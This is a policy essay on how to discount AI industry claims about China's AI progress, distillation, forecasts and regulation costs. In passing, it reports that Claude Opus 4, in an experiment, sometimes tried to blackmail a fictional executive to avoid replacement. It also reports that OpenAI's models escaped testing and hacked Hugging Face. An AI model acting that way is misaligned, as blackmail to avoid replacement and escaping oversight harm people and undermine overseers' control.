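In 2017 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, pull ahead by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence the next year, and Schmidt became its chair. The commission was more careful in its final report in March 2021. It wrote that China had "the might, talent, and ambition to surpass the United States" within a decade if trends did not change. It also asked the government to raise spending on non-military AI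 research to $32 billion a year by 2026.

Schmidt stood to gain from that spending. CNBC reported in 2022 that he and entities connected with him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. According to Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, his family foundation also put nearly $17 million in 2019 into a fund that feeds Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm that invests heavily in AI companies. The commission's report later described Hillhouse as a "$60 billion behemoth" when explaining what the West had to compete with.

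Schmidt's American investments are a better reason to discount his warnings than his Chinese holding. The Chinese holding is embarrassing, but it gave him no reason to exaggerate the threat, because alarm in Washington could lead to sanctions that would hurt Hillhouse. It was also tiny compared with his fortune of more than $10 billion. The watchdog that found the holding began as the Google Transparency Project, which Oracle helped fund while suing Google, but anyone can check the holding in the foundation's tax filings.

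China missed the first two of Schmidt's dates. In May 2024 he made the opposite mistake and said the United States was two or three years ahead. Epoch AI later put China's average lag since 2023 at seven months, so his figure was three to five times too large. An official who thought Schmidt profited from alarm would have been right to discount the 2017 prediction. But the 2024 claim would have misled the same official, who would have given it extra credit because it seemed to go against Schmidt's interest.

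The commission's own warning is harder to judge because it covers the years to 2031 and depends on trends that have since changed. The United States restricted chip exports in 2022, and American companies then spent far more on AI than the commission had asked the government to spend. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that four of them planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend about $53 billion over three years.

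### How far behind Chinese models are

Companies have given very different estimates of how far China trails America in AI. In November 2025 Nvidia quoted Huang as saying that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI". DeepSeek published test results in 2026 that put its V4 Pro model about two months behind. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that an earlier DeepSeek model was close to American ones seven to ten months older.

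The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models but doesn't sell any. CAISI (2026) found V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. To get a figure in months, it borrowed a method from school exams, treating models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

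CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results, giving equal weight to five subjects. It then converts the abilities to a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as good. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

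CAISI then plots each country's best models by release date, draws a trend line through each group and measures by how many months the Chinese line trails the American one. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

If 460 points represent eight months of progress, the frontier was rising by about 58 points a month. The margin of error on V4 Pro's score, 28 points either way, then equals only about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests matters much more and accounts for most of the difference between DeepSeek's two months and CAISI's eight. The table shows some of CAISI's results, including those for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which V4 Pro roughly matched according to DeepSeek's figures.

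| Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Moving programs between languages, not public (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |

A company that published only the first two rows could truthfully say that it had matched Opus 4.6. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, which guards against this kind of selective reporting. Two of the tests also use unpublished questions, so a developer can't easily train a model on the answers.

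CAISI has an interest as well. NIST, its parent standards agency, says that CAISI's work helps to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But it's hard to say which result this favours, because a long American lead makes the government look good and a short one justifies a bigger budget.

The gap of seven to ten months that Amodei gave in 2025 fits these measurements well, even though his company gains from what officials believe about China. The figures from DeepSeek and Nvidia don't fit. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. That estimate covers open models from any country, but the best ones are Chinese.

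Other people report the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. China Daily is state media, but the larger problem is that the percentage gap shrinks as tests get easier for the models. A 460-point lead translates to 43 percentage points on a test where the weaker model scores 50%, but only about 5 where it scores 95%. A falling percentage can therefore mean that China is catching up or that all the models are nearing a perfect score.

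Progress also varies by subject. In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best public American models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But Kimi K3 was far behind when the American and British governments tested it on hacking.

### The claim that Chinese labs copied American models

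In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each accused Chinese developers of distilling their models. These accusations combine three claims: that distillation happened, that it happened on a large scale, and that it explains why Chinese models are so good. Each claim needs separate evidence, and the labs' financial interest affects each one differently.

All three companies sell access to closed models and lose customers to cheaper Chinese ones, which officials may restrict if they regard them as stolen. Anthropic also campaigns for tighter chip controls, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that in a May blog post the company argued for both these controls and action against Chinese intellectual-property theft. OpenAI made its accusation in a memo to a House committee and asked the government to help the industry agree on defences. Google's accusation came from its threat-intelligence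 group, whose findings also advertise the company's security services. But each lab was also admitting that it had failed to stop people copying its product, which companies usually don't like to tell investors.

Most of the evidence is private. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, but outsiders can't see the account records that would connect this activity to a particular Chinese lab. The company has a legitimate reason to withhold the records, because publishing them would show copiers how it catches them. An auditor could still examine the records in confidence.

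An official should not treat accusations from three labs as fully independent evidence. Suppose each lab would make the accusation 95% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. Three independent accusations would raise an official's confidence from 50% to 93%. If whatever led one lab to make a false accusation would lead the others to make it too, the three accusations would raise it only to 68%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, because the labs share a motive and, as Chan notes, now share information about distillation, but each has its own records.

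Congress and the press added less independent evidence than it seems. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told the House committee that independent reporting had corroborated the charge against DeepSeek. Mahmood works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump. Mahmood cited two news stories, with headlines about OpenAI looking into the matter and a White House official repeating the charge. In 2025 the committee had found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation to build its R1 model, but had relied partly on what OpenAI told it. An official who treated OpenAI, the committee and the newspapers as separate sources would have counted OpenAI's claim at least twice.

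Mahmood also mentions that V3, the model underneath R1, often called itself ChatGPT. This is some evidence that DeepSeek deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's output, but V3 could also have learned this from the web, which by 2024 contained a lot of text that ChatGPT had written. DeepSeek gave this second explanation in 2025, saying it had not deliberately included OpenAI's output when training V3.

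Much better evidence came from Chinese researchers. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, a Shanghai university team described training a version of Alibaba's Qwen model on about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. In another, Alibaba's own researchers used two OpenAI models to generate training material. An earlier Reuters review, described in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), found military researchers doing the same with output from OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these researchers was trying to support an American lab's claims. However, their papers don't show that anyone used fraudulent accounts or that a flagship model depended on the technique.

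The evidence on the scale of the copying is weaker. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory on distillation. They put the total at billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) across millions of exchanges. The agencies may have intelligence that the labs lack, but the copying happened on the labs' servers, so the labs' records were probably one of the agencies' sources.

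The 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported are a lot compared with the data used in late-stage training, but few compared with all the text a model learns from. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for one late stage of R1's training, so 16 million would be enough for 20 such stages. But it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. If each exchange yielded 1,000 tokens, all 16 million would come to about 0.1% of that. This is plenty to teach a model how to work through a hard problem, but not to teach it most of what it knows. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000, or 1%, to DeepSeek, the company people talk about most.

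When American officials complained about distillation at a meeting in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. This response comes close to accepting that it happens. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to train competitors.

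The same month, a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3, according to Digital Journal's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (2026). China rejected the accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026)). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quoted researchers who saw no evidence for the charge and pointed to the model's technical innovations. Shen's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, has its own conflict of interest, because Alibaba bought it in 2016. But the researchers were right that the White House had asked people to take its word for the charge.

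If the official was referring to Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, Moonshot had less than seven weeks to use it before releasing K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers late in training, but it must have built most of K3 before Fable 5 came out. The Decoder says that K3's poor hacking results support the accusation. American labs' models refuse many hacking requests, so a lab that copied their answers would have fewer hacking examples to learn from. But a lab that never copied anything could also produce a model that is weak at hacking, so the results are only slight evidence.

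People disagree most about whether distillation explains Chinese progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this, saying that better engineering, algorithms and data mattered too. Chan wants distillation stopped but agrees that it doesn't fully explain China's progress, because it can improve a model only so far and Chinese labs have published real innovations.

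Mahmood argues that Chinese labs must be copying because their models consistently trail American ones by a few months. But the labs would also stay a few months behind if they were reading American papers, hiring people with American experience and working out how each new product was made. Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up their progress.

A better test is what happens when distillation gets harder. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes safeguards Anthropic announced in October 2026. One stops users from editing a conversation's history, a trick that can help them extract the model's reasoning. A month later, Z.AI was behind schedule with its next flagship model, and a person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese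 AI model development* (2026)). The delay supports Washington's view, but it is a single case explained by one anonymous person, and AI models are often late. Z.AI also released a smaller model that month, which it says matches models about three to four times its size because of a new design.

The test will soon be harder to interpret, because on 19 November a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If they do, officials will struggle to tell whether the labs fell behind for lack of the chips or for lack of the answers.

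| Part of the claim | Best evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers trained models on American output | Their own papers and patents | Very well |
| Named Chinese labs did so on a large scale through fraudulent accounts | The labs' private records and the agencies' advisory | Fairly well, but outsiders can't check the numbers |
| Distillation is the main reason the gap is small | An official's opinion and one delayed model | Poorly |

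The labs gain most from the third part. If Chinese labs can't keep up without copying, officials have more reason to protect American models. A committee that accepted the first part could easily accept the other two, because all three usually appear in the same letter.

### Forecasts about the labs' own progress

In the best-known forecast by a lab leader, Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in a year. Those periods ended in September 2025 and March 2026. His company sells a coding assistant, so it benefits if customers believe the forecast.

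In October 2025 Amodei said the 90% figure was true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with, but he hadn't limited his original forecast to them. The forecast was almost certainly too early for the industry as a whole. Google's chief executive had said in April 2025 that engineers were accepting AI suggestions in well over 30% of the company's new code, so AI's share there would have had to almost triple in five months to reach 90%.

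Figures that Google DeepMind published in October 2026 suggest the second date was also too early. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that AI now wrote most of the lab's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The lab saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal index of what its models can do had risen at a steady rate, and the lab attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

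AI can write most of a lab's code without making research much faster. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time in a research project and AI makes that part three times as fast. The project then takes

0.70 + 0.30 / 3 = 0.80

of the time it used to, so research goes 1.25 times as fast. If problems are also getting harder, the lab may see no speed-up at all. Amodei's forecast could therefore have been exactly right about code and still have misled a listener who thought that it meant research would soon run itself.

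Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression seven weeks later. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements can both be true if AI contributed a lot to gains that would otherwise have slowed, or if things have changed since the lab collected its data.

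Both claims also suited the lab. "No significant speed-up" is reassuring to regulators who worry about AI escaping control, and "a major factor" presents Google to customers and recruits as a leader in the field. The October report deserves more weight because it gave figures for a defined measure that the lab could repeat next year. A committee could ask Kavukcuoglu to restate his claim as a change in the index.

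Sceptics have also made mistakes, and some of them stand to profit too. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. LeCun later founded a company to build a different kind of AI. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has founded AI companies and written books criticising current methods, wrote in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". He was wrong, but his more specific predictions for 2025 were much more accurate.

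| Forecast | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In two or three years, AI could seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Amodei, 2023 | About right |
| AI will be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025 | Elon Musk of xAI, 2024 | Wrong |
| AI will write 90% of code by September 2025 | Amodei, 2025 | Too early, except perhaps at Anthropic |
| No text-only model will learn that objects move with a table | LeCun, 2022 | Wrong |
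| Deep learning is hitting a wall | Marcus, 2022 | Wrong |
| AI will replace less than 10% of the workforce in 2025 | Marcus, 2025 | Right |

### Whether a discount would have improved a listener's accuracy

A listener could discount lab leaders' forecasts by doubling every waiting time they give. This would have improved Amodei's coding forecast by moving the 90% from mid-2025 to between September 2025 and March 2026, which was still early but closer. It would also have kept the listener from accepting Musk's date. But it would have made Amodei's good 2023 forecast worse by changing "two or three years" to four to six, or 2027 to 2029.

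People without a stake can also misjudge AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and AI experts how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3%, and the AI experts put it at 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

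If an official had averaged the superforecasters' 2.3% with a lab enthusiast's 50%, they would have got 26%. That would still have been too low, but more than ten times the superforecasters' estimate. The lab's staff may have been biased, but they also had results that the superforecasters couldn't see.

A few famous forecasts can't show how often lab leaders are right, but these do suggest that the discount should depend on what is being forecast. Lab leaders have been better at predicting what their models would be able to do than how soon the rest of the economy would use them, and sceptics have done the reverse. A lab leader's claim that a model will be able to do an accountant's work in two years may deserve a fairly small discount. If the same person says that companies will have replaced their accountants by then, an official should allow for a much longer wait.

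Discounting claims about China would have helped with DeepSeek's two months and Nvidia's "nanoseconds", where the direction of the bias was clear. It would have helped little with Amodei's seven to ten months. Anthropic wants officials to think both that China is close enough to be dangerous and that chip controls are holding it back, so a listener would not have known whether to raise or lower the number. The sensible choice was to leave it unadjusted until someone without a model to sell had measured the gap.

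## Claims that regulation would cost a country the AI race

AI companies and their investors often cite China's progress to argue against regulation. Their argument depends on three claims: regulation slows American AI companies, slower companies lose ground to Chinese ones, and losing ground would do more harm than the regulation prevents. They often offer evidence for only one.

The first step depends on compliance costs, delays and whether companies move away. The second depends on how large the American lead is, what limits each country's progress and how heavily China regulates its own companies. To judge the third, an official has to compare the accidents and misuse that a rule would prevent with the consequences of a Chinese lead.

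A rule can slow companies without changing who is ahead. Suppose the United States leads China by eight months, as CAISI estimated in 2026. If a rule holds back every new American model for two weeks of testing, the lead shrinks once, by two weeks. If a rule makes American research 5% slower, the lead shrinks by about 0.6 months a year and lasts about 13 years. It would last longer if Chinese labs learn from American models and papers, because slower American research would then slow those labs too.

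The third step also needs numbers. Suppose a rule cuts the chance of a $500 billion disaster from 2% to 1%, which is worth $5 billion on average, and raises the chance of losing the lead by half a percentage point. The rule is then worth having unless losing the lead would cost more than $1 trillion. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would mean permanent military inferiority will put the cost far higher, and so could reject the rule even if it barely slowed anyone.

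### What executives told the Senate in May 2025

Executives from OpenAI, Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave made the race argument at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, officially recorded in *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair, asked how harmful a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI would be. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied, "I think that would be disastrous." AMD's Lisa Su agreed, and Microsoft's Brad Smith said that preapproval requirements "would really slow innovation in the country".

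Cruz had asked them about an unusually strict rule. Brian Schatz, a Democrat, replied that he didn't think anyone on the committee was proposing European-style preapproval. When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no and added that "some policy is good". The testimony is therefore evidence about what these companies think of licensing, but we can learn little from it about their views on milder rules, such as a duty to publish safety plans.

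Two years earlier, Altman had suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, noted the shift. Altman told Schatz that he had become more afraid of rules going too far as he learned more about how the world works. That may be true, but licensing would also have suited OpenAI better in 2023, when it had fewer serious rivals.

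China's experience is some evidence against the claim that prior approval is disastrous. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public, and its labs have stayed within months of American ones. But those assessments mostly concern political content and don't stop a lab from training a model, so an American safety review could cause more delay.

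Smith's claim to the committee about permit times is easier to check. He said that Microsoft typically gets local and state permits for its data centres in six to nine months, but that a federal wetlands permit often takes 18 to 24 months. If the government's records confirm this, it is a good argument for faster wetlands permits, but not against testing AI models.

Smith also thought the race would depend mainly on whose technology the rest of the world adopts, and wrote that other countries will use American AI only if they can trust it. If he is right, a safety rule that made American models more trustworthy could help the United States win adoption abroad, even if it slowed companies a little.

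Cruz offered Europe as proof that regulation harms an economy. He said the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993, the American one is now more than 50% larger, and European firms get only 6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups. But he credited the difference in growth to technology and shale, and internet rules had nothing to do with shale. The EU's AI Act is also too recent to explain much of the funding gap, since its duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025.

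### The investors' version

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in many AI start-ups, makes a similar argument. In a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, its co-founder Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would dominate it. He wanted American companies to build AI as fast as they could, and opposed rules that would protect the largest ones from competition by start-ups and open models.

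The firm's founders also pay for a political campaign. Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI figures and others. A super PAC is an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the industry's committees want to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push for them.

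Investors are right that a fixed cost hurts small companies most. A $2 million compliance bill is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue but uses up a fifth of the money of a start-up that has raised $10 million. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small developers, so the burden on start-ups is a reason to write a rule carefully rather than to have none.

### Predicted and actual costs of regulation

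Older industries also warned that rules would be ruinously expensive, and researchers have checked some cost predictions. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the expected costs of 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety, with later assessments of their actual costs. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, 14 or more of the 17 errors would be overestimates less than 1% of the time.

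These forecasts came from government agencies, so they don't directly test what companies say, and companies' forecasts may be less accurate. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), an earlier version covering 25 rules, mentions a 1980 review which found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) usually overestimated spending on pollution control and that industry overestimated it by somewhat more. Before the United States limited sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1990, industry estimates ran as high as $1,500 a ton. By the late 1990s, a permit to emit a ton cost about $150.

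One reason for the overestimates is that companies found cheaper ways to comply. Analysts often base the cost of a proposed rule on equipment already on the market, but engineers look for something better only once the rule is certain. The estimate can therefore be too high without anyone being dishonest. Agencies' overestimates are also less likely to be corrected than their underestimates, because companies complain when an estimate is too low and nobody complains when it is too high.

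Some rules also cost less than forecast because they did less than the agencies had planned. Companies spent far less than forecast on a 1976 workplace rule for coke ovens, for example, mainly because they did not fully comply. But for federal environmental and workplace rules, agencies underestimated the cost of each unit of pollution removed about as often as they overestimated it. They consistently overestimated it only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits. A safety law for AI could likewise cost little because labs publish vague plans and change nothing.

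Agencies can overestimate benefits for the same reason. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, later reviews by Resources for the Future, where Harrington and colleagues worked, found that regulators had overestimated benefits by at least 25% for 10 of 22 rules or requirements and underestimated them for six.

Even an unbiased forecast can be too high most of the time. Suppose a rule has an 80% chance of costing $50 million and a 20% chance of costing $300 million. The correct average forecast is $100 million, which is twice the lower cost and a third of the higher one, so it will be too high 80% of the time. Some of the 14 overestimates could have happened this way.

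The EPA partly funded the 1999 work, and Morgenstern was on leave from a senior post there. The agency gains if people believe rules cost less than expected, though it gains nothing from the finding that its rules removed less pollution than it forecast. The Smart Prosperity Institute (2018) stretched the evidence further, writing that the costs of environmental rules are "often overestimated by at least double", a much stronger claim than 14 out of 28.

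Several cases support the companies that warned of high costs:

- A rule requiring a third brake light on cars cost about twice what the government had forecast. Harrington and colleagues left it out of their sample because it was a road-safety rule.
- When the EPA banned the pesticide aldicarb, the substitutes worked much less well than it had expected, and it later allowed aldicarb again in some places.
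- The EPA's vehicle inspection programme slightly underestimated the cost of repairs and greatly overestimated how much they would cut emissions.
- A 1993 rule on coke ovens cost more per unit of pollution than the EPA had predicted, and early signs were that it had contributed to rising imports of coke.

The last case is the closest to the race argument, because foreign producers seem to have gained from an American rule. But a company that uses an American AI model can't always switch to a Chinese one as easily as a steelmaker can switch coke suppliers, because coke is a standard product.

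These comparisons also leave out indirect costs. Harrington and colleagues cite economic models in which the long-run cost to society is 30% to 50% higher than direct spending on compliance. At the time, no one had measured how much individual rules slowed innovation, which is the effect that matters most in the AI argument. If a safety law cost each of four large technology companies $100 million a year, the total would be about 0.06% of the $650 billion they planned to spend in 2026. A delay of several months could matter much more, so a committee should ask companies how many weeks a rule would delay them as well as how much it would cost.

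### Whether California's rules drove developers away

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to run safety tests, undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut the models down promptly. OpenAI opposed the bill, warning in a letter of 21 August 2024 that it would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* reported that the company also argued that only a clear federal framework would help the US keep its advantage over China.

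The *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) from NVCA, the venture capitalists' trade association, warned of "severe unintended consequences" for innovation, California's economy and American leadership in AI. It cited more than 4,200 California AI start-ups that had raised money since 2020, but few of them would have had to comply, because the bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Some might have suffered indirectly if large developers had stopped releasing open models.

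The prediction about engineers was flawed because the bill was not limited to companies based in California, as its author, Scott Wiener, pointed out at the time. A developer that moved to Texas but kept its Californian customers would still have had to obey it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so nobody can test these predictions directly. A year later he signed a weaker law, SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and protects whistleblowers (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell 2025) reported that lawmakers dropped safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. Because SB 53 is weaker, developers who stay under it might still have left under SB 1047.

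There is little sign that SB 53 has caused an exodus. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, which had also opposed the law, now wanted a stronger version. The request came after OpenAI's own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The company may have been trying to repair its reputation, and a stronger law would bind its rivals too. Still, OpenAI would be unlikely to ask for a tougher law if it expected even a weak one to drive out its engineers.

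Moving to another state has also become less useful, because New York and Illinois have similar laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's legislators don't seem worried about companies leaving, since they passed another set of AI bills in 2026 (summarised in Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026).

No one seems to have counted the engineers and founders who left because of SB 53. A count would be hard to interpret because some wealthy Californians were already leaving or threatening to leave over a proposed tax on billionaires. By late 2026, the law had been in force for less than a year and the state was still deciding how to implement it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) predicts that those decisions will matter well beyond California. In September 2026, Newsom asked officials for recommendations on mandatory independent verification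 and kill switches. If California adopts these measures, they will test the 2024 predictions better than SB 53 has.

### Whether companies withheld products from Europe

Companies have made more specific threats about Europe. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the rules were unpredictable. Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back its new AI features there because of an EU competition law.

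| Prediction or threat | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024: SB 1047 would make engineers and entrepreneurs leave California | Untested, because Newsom vetoed the bill |
| Altman, 2023: OpenAI might stop operating in the EU | OpenAI stayed, and signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025 |
| Meta, 2024: no multimodal Llama models for the EU | Meta's licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 excluded EU developers from using them |
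| Apple, 2024: AI features would reach the EU late | They reached European iPhones about five months after American ones |

Companies can therefore mean it when they say they will withhold a product. But a company chooses whether to follow through, so following through doesn't show that the rules forced it to. OpenAI and Google offered multimodal models in Europe while Meta was withholding its own. Neither Meta's case nor Apple's shows the effect of AI safety rules, because Meta's main difficulty was reportedly with data protection law, which limited how it could train on Europeans' posts, and Apple's was with competition law.

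Europeans also lose something when a company withholds a product from them, but China doesn't necessarily gain. A European developer who can't use Llama might choose a Chinese open model or a French one, and only the Chinese choice would support the second step of the race argument.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

When a company asks for regulation, sceptics often cite a 1983 theory by the economist Bruce Yandle. He argued that many lasting regulations are supported both by people with moral reasons and by people who profit. Some American states, for example, banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the legal shops were closed. Politicians could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists.

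Andreessen applied the theory to AI in his 2023 essay. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI could be catastrophic. His bootleggers are the heads of AI companies who would make more money if rules kept out start-ups and open models, along with people whose salaries or grants depend on alarm about AI. He warned that the bootleggers usually get what they want, an outcome close to regulatory capture.

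The theory helps explain why a rule has supporters, but it doesn't show whether the rule is good. Harrington and colleagues mention the chemical company DuPont, which accepted limits on CFC gases. It owned patents on promising substitutes and may have seen the phase-out as a chance to gain market share. Governments were still right to phase out CFCs, because they damaged the ozone layer.

Opponents of regulation can form the same kind of coalition. Some people sincerely believe that fast technological progress is the best way to help humanity, and venture investors profit when lawmakers agree. By his own theory, Andreessen could be a Baptist who sincerely believes this, a bootlegger who profits from it, or both.

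An official can use the theory by reading the details of a proposal, where the interests of companies and the public may differ. A bootlegger wants Sunday sales banned but doesn't want a campaign that persuades people to drink less. Similarly, an AI lab that only wanted protection from competitors would want rules with high fixed costs and no exemption for small developers, while a lab worried about safety would accept rules that could stop its own releases. Companies that want a rule also have a reason to understate its cost, so an official should discount their reassurances as well as their opponents' warnings.

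### Anthropic's testimony and donations

Anthropic asks for regulation but also describes AI development as a race. In June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder and its head of policy at the time, told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that America could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning was "a necessary but not sufficient achievement" because the country also had to get safety right (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*).

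Most of what he asked for would have helped his company. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports and more electricity for data centres. He also wanted agencies to buy directly from AI labs and proposed AI help for every government worker. Anthropic sells models to the government. On safety, he asked for more federal capacity to test models, but he described Anthropic's existing testing arrangement as voluntary and stressed that the company kept "full autonomy" over its releases. In this testimony he asked for no new legal duty that would have constrained Anthropic.

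Clark did volunteer an unflattering fact about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which in an experiment sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. He added that models from every major lab behaved similarly, which made the result less embarrassing for Anthropic. He also said such risks were manageable in America but not in China.

He supported that contrast with the company's own tests. DeepSeek's updated R1 model refused only 4 of 24 dangerous questions about biological weapons, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13. This is some evidence for the third step of the race argument, since it suggests that a Chinese lead would give more people access to less guarded models. But the Claude models also failed to refuse about half the questions, which is a reason to regulate American labs too.

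Anthropic's political donations deserve the same scrutiny as its testimony. It gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and another $20 million in July. When it announced the first donation, Anthropic (2026) said that the policies it supported were not for its own benefit as a developer because they would bring more scrutiny of companies like it. That reasoning holds for transparency rules, which it wanted to apply only to the most powerful models, but not for chip export controls, which it also supported.

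The July list was more mixed. Anthropic (2026) said that governments should ultimately be able to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, which could cost it a great deal. It also asked for action against distillation, which would directly protect its products.

Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the first gift as money to back candidates. The July announcement said neither gift could be used to influence an election, a limit the February announcement had not mentioned. But Axios (2026) reported that Public First Action is tied to three super PACs, and money given for one purpose can free up money for another.

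Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including Anthropic's first $20 million. Suppose the group had planned to spend $40 million of the other $60 million on public education and $20 million on election work. Anthropic's gift could pay for half of the education, which would free $20 million for the group to double its election spending without breaking the condition. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network.

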